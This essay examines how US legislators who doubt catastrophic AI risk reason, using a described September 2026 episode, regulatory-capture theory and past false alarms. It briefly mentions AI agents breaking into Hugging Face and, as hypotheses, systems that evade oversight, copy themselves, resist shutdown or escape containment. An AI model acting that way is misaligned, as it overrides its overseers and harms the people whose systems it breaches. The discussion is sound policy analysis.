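# Are the risks of advanced AI overstated? How legislators who do not fear AI reason about uncertainty

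## What legislators mean when they say they do not fear AI

Legislators who are skeptical about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) believe that warnings about the most extreme harms from advanced AI are overstated, or that lawmakers should not yet act on them. They can still vote for laws against AI-assisted fraud or faked sexual images. Members of the US Congress expressed this skepticism unusually openly in September 2026, after employees of a leading AI company said publicly that the technology could kill everyone.

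The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One example from the spring of 2026 was Mythos, which Anthropic released only to selected customers because of its apparent ability to hack banks and government agencies. A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, unlike everyday harms such as fraud or bias. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes two broad routes to catastrophe. People could use very powerful AI as a weapon, for instance to make biological agents, or they could lose control of a system that evades oversight, copies itself and resists being shut down.

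People in the field often express their worry as p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. These estimates are hard to compare because some people mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. They also vary enormously. Scribner quotes the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99 percent, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, puts it at 10 to 20 percent and adds that anybody who offers such a figure is making a wild guess. So a legislator who calls the warnings overstated is disputing estimates that some of the people making them regard as gut feeling.

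"I don't fear it" is a convenient label for this outlook, not a quotation from any member of Congress. It covers at least four different claims, and a legislator may hold one while rejecting the others. Most of these claims appeared within about a week in September.

### The September 2026 episode

Congress was uneasy well before then. In April a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a press account on the website of Rep. Dave Min, a California Democrat, describes the discussion as turning existential. Rep. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the invited experts whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Rep. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's automated manufacturing to Star Trek and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. In July, agents built by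 OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In early September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the news site Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

On Tuesday, September 8, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. Coxon wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He denied that this was a marketing stunt and said that executives and senior researchers expressed fear in private but toned it down for the press. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) also includes an accusation against both of his recent employers, OpenAI and Anthropic: "Neither company is acting responsibly." Coxon had worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, but only a few months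 of that was at Anthropic.

The departing employee's warning carried more weight because people who still worked at Anthropic agreed with it, as VandeHei and Allen reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads work there on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He thought that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Samuel Marks, another research lead at the company, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

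These statements were qualified, and the qualifications were often lost in the later argument. TechSpot noted that Hubinger called the risk from current models low. He worried instead about a superintelligence that emerges once AI systems can build better versions of themselves. VandeHei and Allen likewise wrote that nobody was describing an imminent threat. They conceded that outsiders could not verify or assess warnings this vague, but still thought it reckless to ignore them because the people issuing them had seen models the public had not.

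*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that within three days dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action. Rep. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Sen. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Sen. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. Sen. Mark Kelly, also an Arizona Democrat, said Washington "needs to wake up and take this seriously", according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). House leaders showed no such urgency. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, planned to use the only four working days left before the midterm elections for a narrow bill on data centers.

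President Donald Trump had already said that week that he had no such concerns. Then on Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman seconded it. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reported that Trump responded on Sunday by calling the warnings exaggerated and blaming unnamed "negative forces", though he allowed that "we can put guardrails". On Monday he posted that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with Trump in a phone call that there was too much alarmism. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) described Trump's administration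 as quietly split over whether to rein in the technology.

Johnson was milder than the president. On CNN that Sunday, the speaker opposed any emergency session or moratorium and asked for "steady hands at the wheel". At a press conference on Tuesday, September 15, he said that the tech industry's concerns about AI wiping out humanity were overstated. He said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). He also warned that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China, and said that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. Johnson predicted that the meeting, held on September 29, would go down as one of the most historic gatherings of its kind (Turton, *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*, 2026). Whatever he meant by "overstated",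 he thought AI deserved the attention of a president and his cabinet.

### Four claims under one label

**The danger is not real.** Trump, who is not a legislator, made this claim most bluntly. Members of Congress were more guarded. Among those named, Johnson came closest when he defended Trump. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the news channel MS NOW, quotes Johnson as saying that Trump was only telling people "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years" and then adding, "That's a hoax."

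That is a far smaller claim than the one in Trump's post. Hubinger's estimate was "more than 10 percent" within a decade, and someone who accepts a figure near 10 percent also believes that humanity will very probably still be here in 2036. Johnson was therefore denying a certainty that Hubinger had not asserted, which does not rebut Hubinger's estimate. The word "hoax" adds to the confusion because it can refer to the danger or to the motives of those who talk about it. Lower (2026) wrote in *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* that Republican leaders called AI "fearmongering" a political hoax. A person can think the fear is politically useful without having any view on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

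A skeptic would have to show that no plausible route leads from more capable AI systems to disaster in order to defend the claim in full. They could argue that such systems will never act against the people who run them, or that people will always be able to stop them if they do. The relevant evidence is technical, and consists of what AI systems do in tests and in the world and how well their developers can control them.

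**The danger is real but exaggerated.** Johnson is the obvious example, based on his remarks of September 15. Supporting this view requires some idea of how large the danger is and a reason to think that those who warn of it have overestimated it. The reason might be their past record, their financial interest, or a flaw in the chain of events they describe. Johnson gave no figure of his own in the remarks that Roll Call reported.

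Showing that the risk is exaggerated may not be enough to show that no law is needed. If Hubinger's 10 percent is too high by a factor of ten, there is still a 1 percent chance that everybody dies within ten years. A legislator might still decide against a law at that level of risk, because it would not work or would cost too much, but he has to say how small the risk is and why a risk of that size calls for no action.

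**The danger may be real, but nobody understands it well enough to legislate.** This view is harder to attribute to a particular legislator. Of the lawmakers Solender quoted, Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, comes closest. He wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking", but he did not say that Congress knows too little to act. He and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, are even sponsoring a bill that would require a "kill switch" in powerful AI systems. In its purer form, the argument is that a law written now would probably target the wrong thing.

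To support the claim that nobody can tell how dangerous AI is, legislators would need evidence about how much researchers understand these systems, whether they are likely to understand more soon, and whether the law under discussion depends on what they don't yet understand. A rule that companies must report accidents depends on much less understanding than a limit on what a model may be able to do. None of this evidence would show that the danger is small. Legislators who make this claim also give up most of their grounds for the previous one, that others have overstated the danger.

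At the April roundtable Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank called the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, said of AI, "I don't think it's going to kill us," according to the account on Rep. Dave Min's website. He then urged the federal government to pay for serious AI safety research, because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work". He was giving a personal judgment of the odds while admitting that it rested on limited knowledge, and he treated that limited knowledge as a reason for the government to act by funding research.

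**The danger is real, but the companies should deal with it.** Sen. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who was about to retire, told MS NOW that the danger is "not a hoax" but "a real thing." He wanted regulation to start with industry, and proposed that the companies set up a kind of Manhattan Project to work out how to regulate themselves and what they would need to punish those who broke the rules. He left room for Congress to legislate later, telling Roll Call that "we could codify some of" the companies' rules.

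Tillis already grants that AI is dangerous, so technical findings about the danger cannot test this view. It depends on whether companies keep voluntary promises when a competitor is close behind, and whether outsiders can tell if they have. Coxon's posts directly challenge the view. According to TechSpot, Coxon described Anthropic as a company that understands the stakes well and is "locked in a race to get there first" because it trusts nobody else to act responsibly. If that is accurate, good intentions inside a company are not enough. Sen. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, reached the opposite conclusion to Tillis and called for strong federal standards with independent testing.

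Johnson appears under three of these headings. He called the prediction of death within ten years a hoax, said the industry's fears were overstated, and said the companies could police themselves. These positions are only loosely connected, though they don't contradict each other outright. His appeal to self-regulation ("If they want to slow it down, they should") makes sense only if the companies might have a good reason to slow down, and proof that they exaggerate would not show that they can be trusted to restrain themselves. Trump's posts are loosely connected in a similar way. On the same day that he called the danger a hoax, he wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, which is an argument that existing law is enough to handle a problem.

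### Disagreement inside each party

Republicans were badly divided over the risks of AI, although the first calls for action came mostly from Democrats. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, which the channel called "an unusually broad break with Trump". Besides Tillis, Raw Story's summary names Rep. Ralph Norman of South Carolina, who did not see the concerns as a hoax, and Rep. Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey, who said that lawmakers should not be "cavalier". Sen. John Kennedy of Louisiana spoke of "the Terminator risk", by which he meant AI systems that become something like an independent species and no longer work for people. Sen. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called the president's stance "the least popular position in America", but that remark is about its politics and does not show what Cramer thinks of the danger.

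A dozen or so Republicans is a small part of the more than 250 in the two chambers, and those who stop to answer a reporter's question are not a random sample. Those who rejected the word "hoax" also disagreed about what should follow. Tillis wanted industry to go first, while Sen. Josh Hawley of Missouri had already written a bill with a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, for a federal program to test advanced models. Still, the interviews establish that the president's party had not settled on the view that the danger is unreal, even in the week when he was insisting on it.

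Other reports from the same weeks seem to contradict this, but both accounts can be right. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts* (Prior, 2026) found Republicans increasingly skeptical of the motives behind the industry's appeals, and Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) described them scoffing at the warnings as a money grab. A Republican may think that AI is dangerous and also that the companies hope to profit from the rules they are asking for, and different questions from reporters will bring out different parts of that opinion.

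Some Democrats were also skeptical. The ranking member of one committee (its most senior Democrat), a House member who spoke to Solender on condition of anonymity, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The lawmaker said that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility, but accepted that Congress needed "a better handle" on AI. The lawmaker favored a select committee because it would be a waste to have personal staff learn the subject when such a panel could "do that work for me". The lawmaker thus rejected the extreme forecast while admitting to not having studied the subject. Because the lawmaker would not speak on the record, it is unclear how many other Democrats agree.

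Johnson attributed the alarm to the election campaign. "We're 49 days out from an election," he said on September 15. "A catastrophe is created, the media gets spun up." This explanation can be partly tested, because if the campaign had been the main cause, the worry should have faded after the vote on November 3. But on November 29 Rep. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, told a CBS interviewer that there "absolutely has to be guardrails" and that without them the world would end up in "a very, very dangerous place". CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"* (2026) reported that he urged Congress to step in and work toward an international solution. WHP 580's *Fitzpatrick Calls For Global AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that he compared the problem to climate change because no country could solve it alone. Trump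 had also compared the two in September, but to dismiss both as hoaxes.

Fitzpatrick had just lost his bid for reelection, so he had no campaign reason to sound alarmed, which counts a little against Johnson's explanation. His statement is weak evidence of any wider change after the midterms, since he was repeating what other Republicans had said in September and will have no vote in the next Congress. Several Democrats had promised before the election to take up AI in 2027 if they won a majority. Rep. Joe Morelle of New York told Solender that it should be one of the party's top priorities, but Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, had not yet decided whether to back even a select committee.

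## Why the warnings are discounted: the motives of those who warn, and past false alarms

Many of the Republicans who dismissed the September warnings talked mostly about the companies that build AI rather than AI itself. Sen. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told Raw Story that much of what he had heard looked like "rent-seeking by giant companies", which means using government rules to gain profit or block competitors. Sen. Rick Scott of Florida recalled that businesses had asked him for regulation when he was governor, and he took the request to mean "I don't want any competition". Rep. Brad Knott of North Carolina made a similar argument to Fox News Digital, according to Prior. Knott distrusts big businesses that want "to leverage big government to suppress competition", and he thinks AI will stay beneficial only if people have more than one supplier to choose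 from.

Sen. Ted Budd, also of North Carolina, wondered whether the companies had a different motive and were "generating their own demand for future security products". Rep. Troy Downing of Montana did research at New York University's Courant Institute before founding a software company. He said that anyone "crying gloom and doom" could stop the work "in their own shops", so something else had to be going on.

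Cruz had set out the fullest version in the summer of 2024, in remarks that appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He called it "a tale as old as time: regulatory capture". In his account, wealthy AI entrepreneurs hype their inventions as uniquely powerful and dangerous. Their companies then place former employees in the executive branch and Congress, where they write the rules for "responsible" use. The companies applaud the new bureaucracy, which protects them from smaller rivals, enriches consultants and drives innovation to China.

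This suspicion is partly reasonable, because the companies know far more about their products than any senator does, senators can't easily check what the companies tell them, and the companies are asking for a law at the same time as they give the warning. But Cruz, Scott and Knott mainly argue that the law would be a bad one, and only Downing says that the executives don't believe their own warning.

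### Stigler, Yandle and the theory of capture

The suspicion has a basis in academic economics. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation generally exists because industries want it, not because governments set out to correct market failures. A government can give an industry money, keep out new firms, restrict substitute products or fix prices. A few firms each stand to gain a lot from such favors, so they organize and lobby. The cost is spread across millions of consumers, who each lose too little to organize against it. One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be higher in states where many farmers owned trucks, and in states where rail freight traveled too far for trucks to compete much with it.

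Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although readers now identify the article with it. Readers also admire the article more than they trust its best-known sentence, that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry". An essay on the website ProMarket for the article's fiftieth anniversary lists five weaknesses. The first is that Stigler overclaims, and the essay's first example is that sentence.

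Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, defends a milder version that fits the AI debate better. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that a rule can do some good for health or safety and still favor large firms. Drug companies in the United States have to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, which a big established company can afford much more easily than a small one. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their administrative costs led many small banks to close. Neither example suggests that the industry invented the danger of unsafe drugs or bank failures.

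In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, added an account of moral language to the theory. He noted that people often want protection through regulation, not from it, and traced the habit back to London weavers who got a rule about cloth into the Magna Carta. His title refers to laws that close liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support them because they sell more illegal liquor when the legal shops are shut. The Baptists supply the public justification, the bootleggers have the money at stake, and a politician can please both while talking only about morals. According to an extract in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), Yandle thought a carefully built rule could serve all kinds of anticompetitive goals while citizens believed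 it served only their interests.

When this theory is applied to AI, the researchers who fear extinction are the Baptists and the companies are the bootleggers, though one company can employ both, and one executive can be both. Legislators who cite this kind of theory tend to leave out that Yandle's Baptists are sincere and that liquor really does ruin some people's lives. The theory helps predict who will support a law and who will try to write its details, but it can't show whether drinking is harmful. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle himself called it a "crude theory" of the demand for regulation.

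### What the companies have asked for

If the companies wanted to shut out rivals, we would expect them to have lobbied for rules with high fixed costs that newcomers would also have to pay, such as licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI did suggest licensing powerful models when he testified to the Senate in 2023, which fits Cruz's account well. But he later reversed himself. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* reports that at his first major congressional hearing of Trump's second term, Altman said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". It guesses that he was representing his business and adapting to the changed mood in Washington.

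Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety practices, and praised it for exempting startups and smaller companies. A firm trying to keep startups out would be unlikely to want that exemption. But the same statement shows another commercial interest. Anthropic said that it already published this kind of information, and that without a law the leading labs might face growing incentives to cut back on safety and disclosure. The law therefore required little new work from Anthropic and stopped its large rivals from saving money by doing less. This gave Anthropic an advantage over OpenAI and Google, not over the small challengers that Knott wants to protect.

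In June 2026 Anthropic went further, when Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A Reuters story in the Miami Herald reported that Anthropic also asked Congress not to override state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal one. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of locking in its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing, and critics made roughly those accusations three months later.

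AI companies do not lobby as a bloc. When the Massachusetts legislature considered an AI safety bill, Anthropic supported the Senate's version, while OpenAI objected to its wording and preferred a requirement like one in an Illinois bill (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*). In August 2026, some of the largest US technology firms urged Washington to keep the AI market free and competitive, according to the conservative commentator Bolt (2026, *America's Biggest Tech Companies Just Asked Washington, DC*). Six weeks later, Bolt warned that regulation could cement the dominance of big technology companies (2026, *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly*). Both can be true because different firms want different things, but that makes "the industry wants regulation" too simple a premise for discounting the companies' warnings.

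### Anthropic's draft bill

The best evidence of what one of these companies, Anthropic, wants from Congress is a draft bill it had been circulating privately to lawmakers, which Politico published on October 16. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

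Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced in July. Both bills require outside evaluators to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. Anthropic's version sets no standards or licenses for the evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available". To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode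 noted that the draft doesn't require the court to weigh the harm of not blocking it.

The draft would also preempt, or override, several state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. The Commerce Department could never set its own standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so tightening them would take another act of Congress. Hashim did find improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including better provisions on company security and ways to handle models that escape containment. Safety advocates were still angry, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported their complaint that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic conceded that its preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

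This looks like self-interest, and it should lower anyone's confidence that Anthropic will put safety before its business when it lobbies. But it doesn't look much like the self-interest Cruz described, because evaluators without licenses are cheap and a government that can rarely block a model is no great obstacle to a startup. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after the executive branch had targeted it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, likewise concluded that Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone.

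The motive argument can explain a company's request for strict rules as an attempt to exclude rivals, and a request for weak ones as a wish to be left alone. Because the argument fits every possible lobbying position, none of them supports it. To test Cruz's claim, a legislator has to check whether a particular provision would cost a small firm proportionally more than a large one. If it would, an exemption by size or computing budget would usually fix the problem.

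Critics can make the same argument against Cruz. In 2025 he negotiated with Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, over a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Consumer Federation of America called the moratorium "a gift to tech companies" and a "corporate handout". That December the consumer group Public Citizen (2025) told a House committee that Congress had to choose between serving the public and "a narrow set of powerful corporate actors". Some large companies would profit from regulation and others from its absence, so a legislator cannot decide how to vote just by noticing that somebody profits. Cruz does not seem to think the argument rules out every AI law, either. He wrote a law against fake explicit images with Sen. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and by September 2026 he was working with her and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, on an AI safety bill (Gold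 (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

### Why would they keep building it?

Downing's challenge is harder to wave away. If Amodei and Altman believe that their work might end in disaster, why don't they stop?

The usual answer, which Common Dreams quoted in its coverage of Coxon's resignation, combines commercial incentives with "a belief that they are in a race" against less responsible developers. To illustrate the second reason with invented numbers, suppose a company puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent if everybody continues, 2 percent if everybody stops, and 11 percent if it stops alone, because its rivals would continue without their most careful competitor. The company should keep building, since stopping alone would slightly raise the risk and lose it all its revenue. Downing's inference fails because a company that sincerely held these estimates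 would also ask for a law that stops everybody while it kept building.

The argument fails only if the company's numbers are right, and the skeptics have reason to doubt them. Every developer can tell itself that the others are less responsible, and they can't all be right. If a leading company stopped, its rivals might feel less pressure, or governments might be frightened into acting, and the risk would then be well below 11 percent. Believing in a race also lets the company do what it already wanted to do. A company can also slow down without closing, as Anthropic did in November when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Downing can reasonably ask why the companies had not taken smaller steps earlier.

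His test works best on people who can stop working on AI, and an employee can do that by quitting, as Coxon did. If continuing to work on AI is evidence that a person does not believe the warning, then resigning should be evidence that he does. Downing's argument also addresses only whether a few executives are sincere, and an executive who privately thinks the danger is tiny could still be wrong.

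### From distrust to disbelief

A reason to distrust a speaker is a reason to give less weight to what they say, but it is not evidence that they are wrong. This difference is easy to miss in conversation, and a little arithmetic makes it clearer.

Suppose that before hearing from any company, a legislator thinks there is a 5 percent chance that advanced AI is catastrophically dangerous. She also thinks a company would warn about the danger 90 percent of the time if it were real and 30 percent of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, hearing the warning should raise her estimate to about 14 percent. If Cruz then convinces her that companies would warn 90 percent of the time in either case, to gain an advantage, the warning is no longer evidence of danger and her estimate returns to 5 percent. It would fall below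 5 percent only if she thought, implausibly, that companies are more likely to warn when their product is safe.

The distinction matters because most legislators who raise the companies' motives never say how large they thought the risk was before hearing the warnings. If Cruz had independent grounds for putting the risk near zero, discrediting the companies would leave his estimate near zero, but the estimate would rest entirely on those grounds. He offered one in 2024, when he said that the existential dangers were "all theoretical" and that nobody had seen such damage from AI. That argument has to be judged on evidence about AI.

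Sen. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, drew the opposite conclusion from the companies' position. People don't normally hear businesses say that "we got some concerns about our own products", he told Fox News Digital, so they pay attention when it happens (Fox News' *AI safety scare sparks Cap Hill fight over guardrails* (2026)). Kim is right that this is unusual, since the makers of cigarettes, asbestos and leaded gasoline spent decades playing down the harm. But a warning about AI hurts the company less than a warning about asbestos would have, because it also implies that the product is powerful, which appeals to investors. Coxon's claim that executives expressed more fear in private than to the press counts against the marketing theory, since an advertiser would do the reverse, but it is only one former employee's account.

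Some people with nothing to gain from the companies give the same warnings, which is the most useful check on whether the warnings are self-interested. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, was advising people who prioritize safety to leave the frontier companies, according to an October headline in the newsletter Transformer. Calvin, who said that Anthropic's draft bill had made him "viscerally angry", plainly wasn't helping Anthropic to dominate the market. Obernolte, who chairs the House task force on AI, told reporters that there had been "warning shots" and that he feared a "Chernobyl moment", though he agreed with what he took to be Trump's objection to excessive regulation.

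These people have interests too. An advocacy group founded to warn about AI would have trouble raising money if it decided that AI was safe, and a famous scientist may enjoy being listened to. But Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who agreed with Trump that there was too much alarmism, also has an interest, because he sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown. Anyone who discounts Amodei for his motives should discount Huang as well. Even after all this discounting, experts still disagree (a later section reports their estimates), and the worried ones include people with no stake in the companies, so the warnings clearly don't come only from the companies. These outsiders are not fully independent, though, because they get much of their evidence from the companies' own tests.

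### The argument from past scares

A legislator who sets motives aside can still point out that people have panicked about new technology before. Cruz made this argument in a September 2023 statement for a hearing on AI transparency (Senate Commerce Committee's *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives*). He said that automobiles, recorded sound, typewriters and weaving machines had each caused fear and calls for regulation, and that "every time, after the hysteria died down, we adapted". He also praised the 1990s decision to leave the internet mostly alone and complained about "Terminator-style fearmongering".

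His examples are less comforting than they sound. Cars kill more than a million people a year worldwide, and societies adapted to them through regulation, including driving licenses, speed limits, seat belts and crash tests. Hand weavers' incomes collapsed after power looms arrived, as they had feared, even though later generations had cheaper cloth. Recorded sound and typewriters were harmless, but no one had seriously suggested that typewriters might kill everyone.

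There are also too few past cases to support the conclusion. Suppose that each past technology had the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that none did. By a statistical rule of thumb, after *n* trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, provided *n* is reasonably large. Thirty harmless scares would rule out a rate above 10 percent, and it would take three hundred to rule out a rate above 1 percent. Cruz's four examples are too few for the rule of thumb, but the exact formula shows that they rule out only rates above 53 percent. The record is even less informative about human extinction, because nobody would be around to make the list if one of the earlier scares had come true.

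Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation drew a closer parallel in *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios* (2023), testimony to a Senate forum. Omaar recalled the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists had published papers that took such possibilities seriously, and the accelerator's operator still answers the question on its website. The collider started up in 2008, and no such disaster has followed. Omaar thought it would have been misguided to halt the research.

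This example is at least about extinction, and it involves experts. But physicists dismissed the fear on physical evidence, rather than by counting earlier scares. Cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth and other bodies in space for billions of years, at energies higher than the collider could reach, without destroying them. Nobody has a comparable observation about machines more capable than people. Omaar, who drew the parallel, cautioned that "the absence of catastrophe does not mean that policymakers should ignore potential risks". Since experts disagreed and policymakers could not know who was right, she wanted policymakers to look into the risk, and suggested an institute that would watch for signs of human-level AI. The Cato Institute, in a statement that Cruz attached to his own, opposed broad rules but allowed for targeted ones against harms "certain or highly likely to be catastrophic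 or irreversible".

Skeptics have a better example from within AI. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the model nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 is weak by today's standards. Amodei was one of OpenAI's research leaders at the time, and the episode is a fair reason to trust these companies less when they describe what their next product might do. But the harm OpenAI feared in 2019 was modest, and it presented the delay partly as practice for more dangerous models later.

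### How often do regulators fall for a false alarm?

A regulatory false alarm occurs when authorities regulate a suspected hazard that later proves harmless. Critics of precaution have published long lists of them. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner checked these lists in a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, volume 2 (2013). The chapter built on a 2007 paper they wrote with Martin Krayer von Krauss. They collected 88 alleged false alarms from the literature and from interviews, and found that only four were real false alarms: the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a blight of American corn.

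The other 84 cases did not count as false alarms. Some of the hazards were real, and for others the science was still unsettled. In some cases the authorities had never regulated the supposed hazard, so there was no regulatory error to count. Critics had also defined some risks too narrowly, or had described a trade-off between two risks as if one of them did not exist.

The figure of four out of 88 does not mean that 95 percent of warnings are true. Hansen and Tickner started from cases that somebody had already called false alarms, not from a sample of all warnings, so they measured how reliable those accusations were. Their definition was also strict. A hazard that scientists still argue about after decades of regulation does not count as a false alarm, though it may have been harmless all along. They also left out alarms that led to no regulation, such as the one over the typewriter,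 and these make up most of what Cruz was talking about. The agency's two volumes consist mainly of cases such as asbestos, which the editors chose because authorities had ignored good warnings for too long.

The study does establish that legislators should check a list of false alarms before relying on it, and that genuine false alarms can do damage. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and stopped when some recipients developed a rare paralysis.

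Y2K, the false alarm that most people remember, may not have been one. Many older computers stored years as two digits, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars worldwide finding and fixing the faulty code. Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax. But very little would also have gone wrong if the danger had been real and the repairs had worked, so we can't tell from the outcome alone whether the warnings were right.

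Better evidence comes from comparing those who prepared with those who did not. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that countries and small organizations that had done little came through about as well as those that had spent heavily, which suggests that much of the money was wasted. Defenders of the effort reply that the countries that did little had fewer old computers and benefited from repairs that software suppliers had made for everybody. The bug was real. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer that nobody had properly fixed miscalculated the risk of Down syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Even so, the response may have been larger than necessary.

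Both arguments for discounting warnings also apply to Y2K. Many of the loudest warnings came from consultants who charged by the hour to fix the problem, and Budd's question about companies generating their own demand would have been a good one to ask them. But the code did contain faulty dates, and programmers could find them by reading it, whatever they thought of the consultants.

### Which past cases resemble AI?

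The argument from past scares depends on which earlier cases a legislator treats as similar to advanced AI. A legislator who compares it to typewriters and recorded sound can expect the fuss to die down, while one who compares it to chemicals that specialists warned about, such as asbestos and leaded gasoline, should expect the warnings to be right and the response to come decades late. A third possible comparison is with prophecies of the end of the world. All of these have failed, but that has to be true of any we can look back on, because nobody would have survived one that came true.

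Scientists' warnings about their own work seem the closest match to the situation in September 2026, but even these have a mixed record. Leo Szilard and other physicists worried in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction would lead to bombs of enormous power, and they were right within six years. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that spliced DNA from different organisms. They agreed on safety rules the following year and relaxed them later, when the hazards they had feared did not appear. Skeptics can call that a false alarm, but it did little harm, and the biologists could relax the rules only because they had kept doing experiments that showed how dangerous the work was.

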